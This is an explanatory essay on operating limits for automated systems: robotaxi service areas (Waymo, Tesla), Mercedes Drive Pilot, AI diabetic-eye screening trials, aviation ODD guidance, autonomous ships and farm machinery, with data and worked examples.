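|---|---|
| October 2020 | Opens driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles near Phoenix |
| August 2023 | Reports that its cars can handle heavier rain and fog |
| June 2024 | Opens the service to everyone in San Francisco |
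| November 2025 | Starts carrying passengers on freeways |
| September 2026 | Opens public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa |
| October 2026 | Adds nearly 250 square miles in five existing areas |
| November 2026 | Suspends freeway rides |

The table leaves out night because driving at night is not always harder than driving by day. California first let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the streets are quieter.

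Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's 1 September 2026 list of Waymo's fleet and service area in 14 metropolitan regions. The areas total about 1,590 square miles, and the fleet at least 3,800 cars. The October expansion described in Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) brings the area to about 1,840 square miles, 37 times the 2020 figure. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, and puts the number of markets at 15.

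The prediction that service areas would stay small has therefore failed. Waymo's older areas have grown to 350 square miles in Phoenix and more than 330 around San Francisco. But after six years, Waymo still opens only part of a new city at first. Eight of the 14 regions had areas of roughly 50 to 60 square miles, about the size of the first one near Phoenix. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that these included Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which opened to the public that week.

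Waymo's service area is still only about 0.06% of the land in the contiguous United States. That figure understates the size of the service, since hardly anyone wants a taxi in most of that land, but it shows how far Waymo is from a car that can drive anywhere.

A driverless service may also be confined to a small area for reasons other than the car's limits. Understanding AI's *Waymo's next five cities are all in red states* reports that Waymo chose cities in Texas and Florida, where state rules are favourable, while service in Washington, DC, had still not begun months after the company announced plans to operate there. In Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor at the University of Texas, also cites favourable state rules and adds that mild weather may have helped. Better software would let the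 cars handle worse weather but would not remove the legal obstacle.

### What a new city needs

The cost of each new city is harder to judge. In the break-even model of narrow and general machines, a narrow machine loses its advantage when it is used at many sites, because its owner pays for preparation at each one. For a driverless taxi, that preparation is mapping, local testing and any software changes.

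Waymo still maps a city before offering rides there (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*). In Detroit, it also adapted its software to the local traffic signals and drove for months with a person monitoring the car (*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*, 2026). Its engineers also run the software in a virtual copy of the new city to measure how well it generalises (Waymo, 2023).

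Autor was therefore right about the need for a map, but the car now uses it differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning information the car starts with and can revise. The map supplements the sensors and helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. It also leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for anything new, such as a sudden detour, which in 2014 would have made the car hand over to its operator. This is the company's own account, and its cars still handle some differences between map and road badly, such as closed freeway lanes.

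According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the local peculiarities the company has to refine its software for are "becoming fewer with every city". Waymo gives no figures, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

One indirect measure is the time between Waymo's arrival in a city and its first public rides there. Google began testing near Phoenix in 2016, and Waymo opened driverless rides there in 2020, more than four years later. In San Diego the gap was ten months. In Denver it was about a year, judging by *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026), which dates Waymo's arrival to ten months before July 2026. In Detroit, Waymo took eleven months to begin driverless tests, and an analyst expects it to open to the general public in early 2027.

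The comparison with Phoenix exaggerates the improvement, because Waymo spent much of those four years developing the basic system. The recent cities are too few to show a trend, and a shortage of permits, depots or vehicles could delay Waymo in any of them.

The number of launches is more informative. Waymo had five markets in November 2025, almost seven years after it started its first paid service, and 15 by December 2026, so it was opening cities about 13 times as fast as before. If the cost per city had not changed, its annual spending on launches would also have had to rise about 13-fold. That is possible, since Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. But less local work per city probably explains part of the increase.

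Cheaper vehicles also reduce the cost of opening in a new city without making the software more general. Sam Abuelsamid, the analyst who made the Detroit forecast, estimates that Waymo's new Ojai van costs $60,000 to $70,000 fully equipped, compared with $140,000 to $150,000 for the older Jaguar. At those prices, a fleet of 100 vans would save about $8 million. Denver might therefore have been much cheaper to open than Atlanta, even if engineers had done as much mapping and testing in both.

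Some local work remains. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, its cars were already driving on freeways elsewhere but had not begun driverless freeway tests in Dallas. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes those tests as the last step before it could offer freeway rides there. The evidence contradicts the prediction that each city takes as much work as the last, but it cannot show how much the work has decreased.

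### Snow in Denver

Denver is a more direct test of whether skills carry over. Waymo had prepared for snow by driving tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the software learned to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and it slows the car when the tyres lose grip. Waymo also practises skids on closed tracks and simulates rare storms.

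Waymo planned to test in Denver during the winter of 2025–26, but it was warm and dry. Fish (2026) reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that the company said snow driving in other cities would prepare the whole fleet. Waymo opened in Denver in September, so its cars will first encounter much of the city's snow while carrying passengers without a human driver.

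This winter should therefore provide better evidence than another launch in Florida. If the cars run through ordinary snowfalls with few problems, what they learned in Michigan will have carried over to Colorado. Denver will have a fair-weather domain, as the older cities do, if Waymo suspends the service whenever it snows. The result may fall in between, since Waymo plans to set guidelines for when its cars operate in local conditions.

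Besides reducing grip, snow can make it harder to drop off passengers. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, reports that Waymo was still working on where to drop passengers when snowbanks line the street. A passenger who finds a snowbank outside the door can press a button to make the car pull ahead.

### Tesla's software for all roads and its limited taxi service

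Tesla began by generalising. Its Full Self-Driving system is meant to work on almost any road, but the owner must watch the road throughout. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) reports that the system had 1.7 million paying customers in December 2026. A version of the same software runs Tesla's driverless taxis, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

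Even so, Tesla restricted its taxi service when it launched in Austin in June 2025, limiting it to about 20 square miles and putting an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Tesla removed the monitors in January 2026, as Mynet Finans' *Tesla'dan sürücüsüz ulaşımda yeni adım! Bir şehir daha eklendi* (2026) reports. When it launched in Houston in April, it again started with about 20 square miles, according to AframNews' *Tesla Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service Across Central Houston* (2026). Tesla thus began with even smaller areas than Waymo did, although it was committed to driving everywhere.

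Tesla's areas have also grown quickly. The Austin geofence reached about 288 square miles at the end of August 2026 and 690 on 2 December, more than four times Waymo's area in the city. By mid-November, the driverless service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The service does not yet use highways, though Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says it will soon. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla lacks the permits for a driverless service, a person still sits at the wheel.

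A large service area may have few cars and long waits. In June 2026, city officials counted roughly 50 Teslas and more than 250 Waymos in Austin. If *d* free cars per square mile are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√*d*) miles. Even if every car were free, that distance would be 1.1 miles for 50 cars in Tesla's area of about 264 square miles, compared with 0.4 miles for 250 cars in Waymo's 150 square miles. Infobae's *Tesla cubre toda una ciudad con sus robotaxis que se manejan solos* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers sometimes waited more than 30 minutes and that the company missed Musk's target of 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025.

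The fleet has since grown much faster than the area. Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November. Some are Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily in service, and fleets outside Austin can be tiny. Mynet Finans cites a count of five in Miami.

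There is less evidence about safety. In Teslarati's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi geofence in Austin* (2026), a Tesla executive reports more than 380,000 miles without monitors and no notable incidents. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have a 24% chance of having none. Tesla also claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but Waymo counts injuries regardless of who caused them, so the two records are not comparable.

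Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the hope of turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Tesla's driverless operation in eight cities is evidence that this approach can produce a driverless service, but not yet one as large or as well tested as Waymo's.

The two companies also differ on maps. Tesla has long presented its system as working without detailed maps. Infobae reports that Tesla must map every street of a new area and train on local data, but gives no source. If Infobae is right, Tesla's costs for each new city are closer to Waymo's than its public position suggests.

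### Wayve's driving without detailed maps

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, is more committed to generalising. It trains one large neural network to drive from sensor data without a detailed map of the area, and sells the software to carmakers instead of running its own taxi fleet. A carmaker that sells the same car in dozens of countries has good reason to want software that doesn't need such maps, since it can't map everywhere a customer might drive.

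Wayve trained its system mainly in Britain, then took it to the San Francisco area in 2024. It reported that about 500 hours of additional American driving data, collected over eight weeks, brought the system to a similar standard there, even though cars drive on the other side of the road. In Germany, its next country, the system started from a better level than it had in America. The rival view predicts this pattern, with each new place needing less local work.

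But Wayve drove with a person ready to take over. Its results concern how well the software drives, whereas Waymo also has to show that its cars are safe in a city with nobody at the wheel. A company that doesn't need a map has less work to do before entering a city, but it still has to gather that evidence. Its software could adapt to a new city in eight weeks, and the company could still need a year to find out whether failures are rare enough.

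### Equipped roads in China

The best evidence for the prediction that cities would alter roads comes from China. The government promotes "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which cameras, radars and laser scanners at a junction detect traffic, a nearby computer combines their data, and a radio transmitter sends the result to passing vehicles. A car can thus receive data about a cyclist hidden behind a bus, or the colour of a traffic light, without detecting either itself.

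In 2024 the Chinese government chose 20 cities and city groups for trials. Beijing alone planned to spend nearly 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, on a project covering roughly 6,050 junctions. That comes to about 1.6 million yuan a junction, including the shared computers. Few private developers could afford to control the environment on this scale.

Chinese carmakers were meanwhile reducing their dependence on roads mapped in detail beforehand. Detailed maps were expensive to update, and only licensed companies could make them. In 2023 Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several brands, introduced a version that did not need them. XPeng and Li Auto followed, and in 2024 they extended their urban driver assistance from a list of mapped cities to most of the country. The driver must still supervise all of these systems, so they have not increased the number of roads on which a car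 can drive alone.

The carmakers' choice makes sense even if roadside sensors work well. If a city equips 90% of its junctions, spread at random, there is only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all the junctions on a 20-junction trip have sensors. The car must therefore be able to cross junctions without them, and once it can, the sensors are a useful extra. A robotaxi company with a fixed service area could rely on them more heavily, but it would then have to wait for the city to install more before expanding.

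The large American services have grown without such changes. Texas Public Radio reports forecasts that driverless cars will lead to fewer car parks and different lane widths, but planners would make those changes because the cars had succeeded, not to make the cars work. So the prediction about roads is partly true of public spending in China and mostly false of the cars companies have chosen to build.

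### Drive Pilot, a domain too small to sell

Mercedes-Benz kept the domain of its Drive Pilot system small. In December 2021 Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system to meet the international requirements, and Mercedes offered it in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

Mercedes's Level 3 system was originally limited to 60 kilometres an hour, which confined it to dense traffic, but the limit later rose to 95. The American version, introduced in 2023, worked only on certain stretches of freeway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers paid for the equipment and then $2,500 a year to use it.

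Some invented numbers show why this was hard to sell. Take a driver who spends 300 hours a year in the car, 40% of them on approved freeways. Traffic is slow enough for Drive Pilot during 15% of that time, and 80% of those hours have clear daylight. The system is then available for

300 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 14.4 hours a year,

and each hour costs about $174. Without the speed limit, it would be available for 96 hours, at about $26 each. Each restriction may sound reasonable alone, but they multiply.

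In January 2026 Mercedes decided to leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. It also left the system out of the updated EQS. The company cited weak demand and high production costs. The equipment also limited how far the domain could be extended. According to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, the old computer was not powerful enough to raise the top speed from 95 to even 100 kilometres an hour. Luminar, which supplied the laser scanner, went bankrupt after Mercedes ended their contract.

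Mercedes is replacing it with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights in towns as well as on motorways. The new system is only Level 2, so Mercedes gave up some automation in exchange for a much wider range of roads.

Sources disagree about whether Mercedes will continue with Level 3. In November 2026 Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reported that Jörg Burzer, the chief technology officer, intended to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz, citing a June statement from the company's head of driver assistance, reports that Mercedes has not abandoned Level 3 and is working on a version for speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour and more kinds of weather. Mercedes's chief executive had predicted in January that the technology would return in two to three years. Auto.cz is probably right about the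 plans, since Burzer himself discussed a new Level 3 version in October.

On either account, buyers would not pay enough for a very small domain, and Mercedes responded by trying to build a more capable product. This qualifies the economic argument that customers won't pay for abilities they don't use, because Drive Pilot's customers had plenty of use for a wider domain than the system could provide.

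### Limits at launch and aims in research

A company's small launch area is weak evidence of what its engineers are trying to build. In 2022, when Waymo served only a few places, it described its goal as software that could "generalize from place to place" and reported testing in 13 states (Waymo, 2022). It now says it is replacing many specialised modules, such as separate detectors for pedestrians and cars, with fewer, larger models trained on more data. Waymo would have had little reason to pursue that goal or make that change if it had been content to operate in one prepared suburb.

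Companies have an interest in describing their software as general, so their conduct is better evidence than their descriptions. When Waymo recalled its cars over a problem with closed freeway lanes, the recall covered the whole fleet, from Phoenix to Miami. This suggests that all the cities share the same driving software rather than each having a separate narrow system.

Tesla shows most clearly why a company that aims to drive almost anywhere still restricts its launch. If software made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to catch about one a year, and might consider the system excellent. A driverless fleet that covers 100,000 miles a day would make ten a day, with nobody to catch them. A car without a driver therefore has to meet a higher standard, which is why Tesla can sell its supervised system for almost any road while keeping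 its driverless taxis, which use closely related software, inside a geofence.

A restricted service can also fund improvements and supply data for them. Waymo's cars encounter unusual events while carrying passengers, and its engineers can use the recordings to train and test later versions. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists ten countries abroad where it hopes to operate. Those plans would make little sense if the company expected to repeat all its development work in each city. Tesla collects much of its data from customers who supervise their own cars, so it could pursue general driving for years before it had a driverless service to restrict.

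Restriction could still slow improvement if a company stopped expanding once its domain became profitable. A robotaxi company might earn enough in sunny cities that it leaves snowy ones to competitors. So far, the leading developers have kept expanding their domains, perhaps because their investors expect a much larger market. According to Understanding AI, a taxi service without freeways would have had little chance in sprawling cities such as Dallas and Houston, so Waymo had a commercial reason to add them.

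These companies have generalised only within driving. Waymo's software may be able to drive in Denver after learning in Phoenix and Michigan, but it cannot carry a passenger's suitcase to the door, and nobody has trained it to. The history of driverless cars is therefore good evidence against the claim that developers settle for small domains, but weak evidence that they will build machines that can do many different kinds of work.

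## Operating limits in medicine, aviation, shipping and farming

Developers of driverless cars define the cars' operating limits mostly by streets, weather and traffic. Medicine, aviation, shipping and farming also limit where and when a machine may work, but their limits may concern a patient's eye, the last minutes of a flight, a ship with a small crew, or a field that changes as a tractor ploughs it. Not all of these industries use the term ODD, and medicine had a similar practice long before driverless cars.

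### Intended use and a test for diabetic eye disease

A medical device's intended use is the purpose for which its manufacturer offers it. In the United States, the label also gives indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. Regulators evaluate the device only for that use, so the statement of intended use works much like an ODD. It is less binding, because American doctors may legally use a device on patients the label does not cover, whereas a passenger cannot direct a driverless taxi outside its geofence.

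In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness but is treatable if doctors find it early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so the developers designed the test for primary-care practices.

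The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the test to adults who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, sets the minimum age at 22 in its *Indications for Use* and excludes people who are pregnant, have blurred vision or floaters, or have had retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections in the eye. Many of these people need to see a specialist whatever the software's result. The software does not screen for glaucoma, so a patient with a clear result still needs other eye checks.

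*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary-care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, the software checked whether the photographs were in focus, well exposed and aimed at the right part of the retina. If three attempts failed, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times.

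Only photographs that passed this check went on to the diagnostic software. The manufacturer tells clinics that if the test gives no result, they should retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. In driverless-car terms, the quality check detects a domain exit and the referral is the fallback.

To find out which patients had the disease, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of their eyes, and three expert readers graded the images. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had both an expert grade and a result from the software. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of about 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a test clears, was 90.7% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had deliberately recruited.

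The software missed 25 people and flagged 65 unnecessarily, but it detected all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. Sensitivity and specificity both beat their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. The company that makes the software paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the software and the results until the data were final.

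A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their stricter comparison. The experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, so they could show disease that the software could not detect. Operators with four hours of training may also have taken poorer photographs than a professional would.

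The quality check rejected few patients. The software gave a result for 96.1% of those the experts could grade, although nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system had also performed well in the laboratory, with an accuracy above 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use it in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait ten weeks for a result. Google's system could in principle provide a result in less than ten minutes.

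The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They had to tell patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurses saw no sign of disease. The system also needed an internet connection to process the images, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours because the connection was slow.

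Rejecting poor photographs was cautious, since grading them anyway could have meant missing disease. But Google had fixed a quality standard that the clinics often could not meet with their rooms and schedules. The clinics could have darkened the rooms, spent more time on each patient or used pupil-widening drops. Google could also have adapted the model to cope better with imperfect images, which its team did consider.

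### Results from later deployments

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites, in which the system graded patients and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so these figures reflect the software's accuracy better than the performance of the whole service.

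By 2025 the system had screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which Google staff co-wrote, examined a random sample of 4,537 patients. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97%, and the few severe cases that the system graded too low still qualified for referral. But the system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. At least 351 patients in the sample therefore had photographs that the system rejected but human graders could grade. Patients over 60 were more than twice as likely as younger ones to have a photograph rejected.

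IDx-DR did much worse in a German diabetes hospital than in the American trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system graded only 63.4% of 875 patients. It rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff could not get a full set of images for the remaining 10.5%. The hospital used the system outside its American label. It used no pupil-widening drops, allowed no retakes after a rejection, and included children and people who had already had eye treatment.

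The German results show why the American conditions mattered. Even in a dark examination room, some patients' pupils stayed narrower than 3 millimetres, and the software could grade only 32% of those patients. With practice, the share of a medical student's patients who were rejected fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. The student examined only 86 patients, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the benefit of four hours of training may not last.

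The software also often rejected patients with damaged eyes, including 61% of those with a documented cataract obscuring the right retina. Digital Diagnostics warns that if the test gives no result even after eye drops, the patient may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens sight. A rejected photograph is therefore a reason to examine the patient, and a clinic that excludes such patients from its accuracy figures omits many of its hardest cases.

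A competing program, RetCAD, scores every image it receives and marks the poor ones. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared it with IDx-DR on 1,716 patients from the same hospital, some of whom were probably in both studies. Among patients with a grade, IDx-DR detected 90% of those with more than mild disease and RetCAD detected 70%. If the hospital referred everyone with a positive result or no result, using IDx-DR would lead to 900 referrals to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them only because the program had not graded the patient. Using RetCAD would lead to 369 referrals but miss 13 severe cases, compared with 2 for IDx-DR.

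Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered the score at which RetCAD recommends a referral. With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed only 2 severe cases and referred 766 people. This suggests that software that always gives a result can work as well as software that rejects poor images, provided the referral threshold is low enough. But they chose the new threshold and measured its performance on the same patients, so it may work less well on others.

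Manufacturers have also widened the permitted conditions. Eyewire's *FDA clears AEYE Health's autonomous AI for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reports the first clearance of such a test with a handheld camera. The test needs one image per eye, and the company says it gives a result for over 99% of patients. Early use in the United States was light. Brant and colleagues cite only 3,440 AI eye screenings recorded from 2019 to 2023 in a database covering 107 million patients.

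### A domain for the aircraft and one for the component

In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea of an ODD to both a whole system that uses AI and each machine-learning component inside it, but reserves the term "operational design domain" for the component. It calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". The two sets of conditions differ because a component receives only certain inputs.

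Suppose an aircraft has a camera system that locates the runway during the approach. The system's domain might specify the approach phase, certain airports and at least 5 kilometres of visibility. The component that analyses the images needs limits on whatever affects an image, such as brightness, distance to the runway and camera angle. If the sun is low and shines straight into the lens, the component may be outside its limits even though the aircraft is within the system's. The component's domain can also be wider than the system's. For example, engineers might train it on images from 6 kilometres away so that it works reliably at 5.

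EASA's component-level domain covers the distribution of values as well as their range. A set of training images could span distances from 300 metres to 5 kilometres, but if 95% of them were taken from beyond 3 kilometres, the set would provide little evidence about the last part of the approach.

Experts usually write these limits before development begins. This is difficult when the limits depend on one another in complicated ways, as an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive the domain from records of conditions that belong in it. They treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute.

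Each recorded point *i* gives any new set of conditions *x* a score *α*ᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores from all *N* points:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*)).

If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The conditions count as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. A point with close neighbours influences a wider area than an isolated one, so one odd recording cannot add a large region to the domain. Engineers can also supply examples that must stay outside the domain. The program then shrinks the influence of nearby points until those examples score below a set limit.

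To choose the threshold, the engineers hold back some of the records and decide what share of similar conditions they will allow the method to exclude by mistake. Christensen and colleagues allowed 10% when they tested the method on early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They used 622,110 recorded points for the part that tells pilots to climb or descend, and 385,925 for the part that tells them to turn. Experts had already defined the correct domain for both parts, so the researchers could compare the derived domains with the experts' definitions.

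More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Many of the test conditions came from parts of the permitted range that the records did not cover, so an aircraft would not necessarily spend half of a flight outside its derived domain.

The method was good at excluding unsuitable regions inside the domain. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data, the simplest alternative, a convex hull (the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points), wrongly accepted 54.7% of test conditions from that region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples of what to exclude.

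A domain derived this way covers the conditions found in the data, whereas SAE defines a domain by the conditions the developer designed the system for. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method will include a dangerous condition if it appears in the records and exclude a safe one if it does not. Collision avoidance is a difficult case because records of ordinary flights contain few near collisions. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as one piece of evidence in a safety case, to be used alongside expert judgement.

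### The crew as part of a ship's limits

An automated ship may have officers on board who can take over, but they may be asleep or eating dinner. Ørnulf Rødseth and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean have therefore argued that a ship's operating limits need to specify more than outside conditions. They use the term "operational envelope" for both the conditions in which the ship is designed to operate and how people and automation share control in each of them. A 2022 ISO vocabulary for autonomous ships also uses the term.

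The automation must give a person at least as much time as they need to respond. Suppose a ship is travelling at 12 knots and its sensors detect an anchored fishing boat 1.5 nautical miles ahead. The ship will reach the boat in 7.5 minutes. An officer on the bridge may need one minute to understand the situation, which leaves plenty of time to turn. An officer resting in a cabin may need ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The ship is therefore inside the envelope only when the officer is on the bridge, even though the sea, the ship and the boat are the same in both cases.

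The operator could keep an officer on the bridge, fit better sensors or slow the ship down. At 8 knots the ship would take just over 11 minutes to reach the boat, which gives the resting officer about a minute to act. With so little time, the operator might allow rest only in open water with little traffic. SAE's levels fix what a driver must do while a feature is on, but a ship's envelope can change the crew's duties several times during a voyage. Two otherwise identical ships can have different envelopes because one has fewer officers.

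Stopping is also a weaker fallback at sea than on a road. A ship that stops its engines drifts, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. Near rocks it may be safer to keep going slowly under power, so the planned fallback has to depend on where the ship is.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is introducing its code for autonomous ships in stages. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, it planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and then gather experience with it. A mandatory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. The IMO has agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who may be ashore. Until the mandatory code applies, approval depends largely on the country where the ship is registered and on those whose waters it enters.

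### Fields that change during the work

A tractor drives to do another job, such as sowing or spraying. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) set out to adapt the road standards to this work and found three main differences. Farm machines have unusual shapes, they change the field as they go, and they usually travel at no more than 20 kilometres an hour.

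Slow vehicles can stop in a much shorter distance. A car braking gently from 108 kilometres an hour takes 150 metres to stop, while a tractor braking at the same rate from 20 kilometres an hour takes about 5. A wide machine can lose part of this advantage when it turns. Felske and colleagues mention sprayers more than 48 metres wide. If a tractor pulling a 48-metre boom turns in a circle with a radius of 12 metres, the outer tip of the boom follows a circle with a radius of 36 metres and moves three times as fast as the tractor. When the tractor is travelling at 8 kilometres an hour, the tip moves at 24, far to the side of any sensor on the cab.

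The changing field was harder to fit into ASAM's road format. A mower's domain might permit only grass between 60 and 100 centimetres tall, but after one pass the grass behind it would be 8 centimetres tall. If these limits were fixed, the mower would be outside its domain when it turned round. Felske and colleagues therefore added the farming process to the categories they borrowed from the road format, so that an attribute can have a starting value, an event that changes it and a value afterwards. The mower's domain could then include tall grass before the cut and short grass after it.

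They also added a process layer to a German research project's six-layer model for describing road scenarios. Engineers use the seven layers to generate scenarios, then compare these with the written domain. If a scenario reveals a missing condition, they revise the domain and check again. This could catch omissions such as the mown grass, but only if somebody thinks of a scenario in which it matters.

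Farm work can also change the conditions around a machine, so the framework lists dust from the machine itself under environment. A combine harvester in dry wheat might start in clear air and raise enough dust to block its cameras' view within minutes, especially when the wind blows from behind. A car seldom creates the conditions that take it outside its operational design domain. Felske and colleagues demonstrate the framework on constructed examples, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for machines in daily farm use.

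### Who checks the limit and who pays for a refusal

The developer or operator proposes the limit in all four fields, but the checks and the cost of stopping differ:

| Setting | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | Usual cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Manufacturer | Regulator before sale, then clinic staff and the quality software | Another appointment, perhaps a late diagnosis |
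| Aircraft component | Manufacturer | Aviation authority, then monitoring software and pilots | More work for the pilots |
| Ship | Designer and owner | Country of registration, then the officers | An officer's time, a slower voyage |
| Farm machine | Manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer, then the farmer | Delay, perhaps a spoiled crop |

Pilots and ships' officers are trained to take over from automation, and their employers pay them to be available, but a patient whose photograph is rejected by the software usually has to travel to find someone who can do the screening. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software rejects the photographs of 200, 48 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. If all 200 were referred and went, the specialist would see all 48, whereas software with 87% sensitivity would have detected about 42 if it had graded their photographs. The other 152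 would lose a day unnecessarily, and the specialist would have less time for other patients.

Many of the 48 patients would not go to a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes an American one in which 35.5% of patients attended a follow-up within three months of AI-assisted screening, against 12% in the comparison group. At the 35.5% rate, only about 17 of the 48 would see a specialist. People who know only that a photograph failed may be less likely to go than people told they have a disease.

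A strict quality standard can therefore improve the manufacturer's accuracy figures while leaving patients and clinics to deal with the rejections. In the German comparison, IDx-DR's sensitivity for more than mild disease fell from 90% to 53% when Poschkamp and colleagues counted patients without a result as undetected. This method is too harsh if the clinic refers those patients and they attend, but a buyer needs both figures. Brant and colleagues note that Google set its standard to protect diagnostic accuracy and could adjust it for each institution. A clinic a day's journey from the nearest specialist might reasonably accept poorer photographs and train its nurses to judge the borderline ones.

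## Can a general-purpose AI model have an operating domain?

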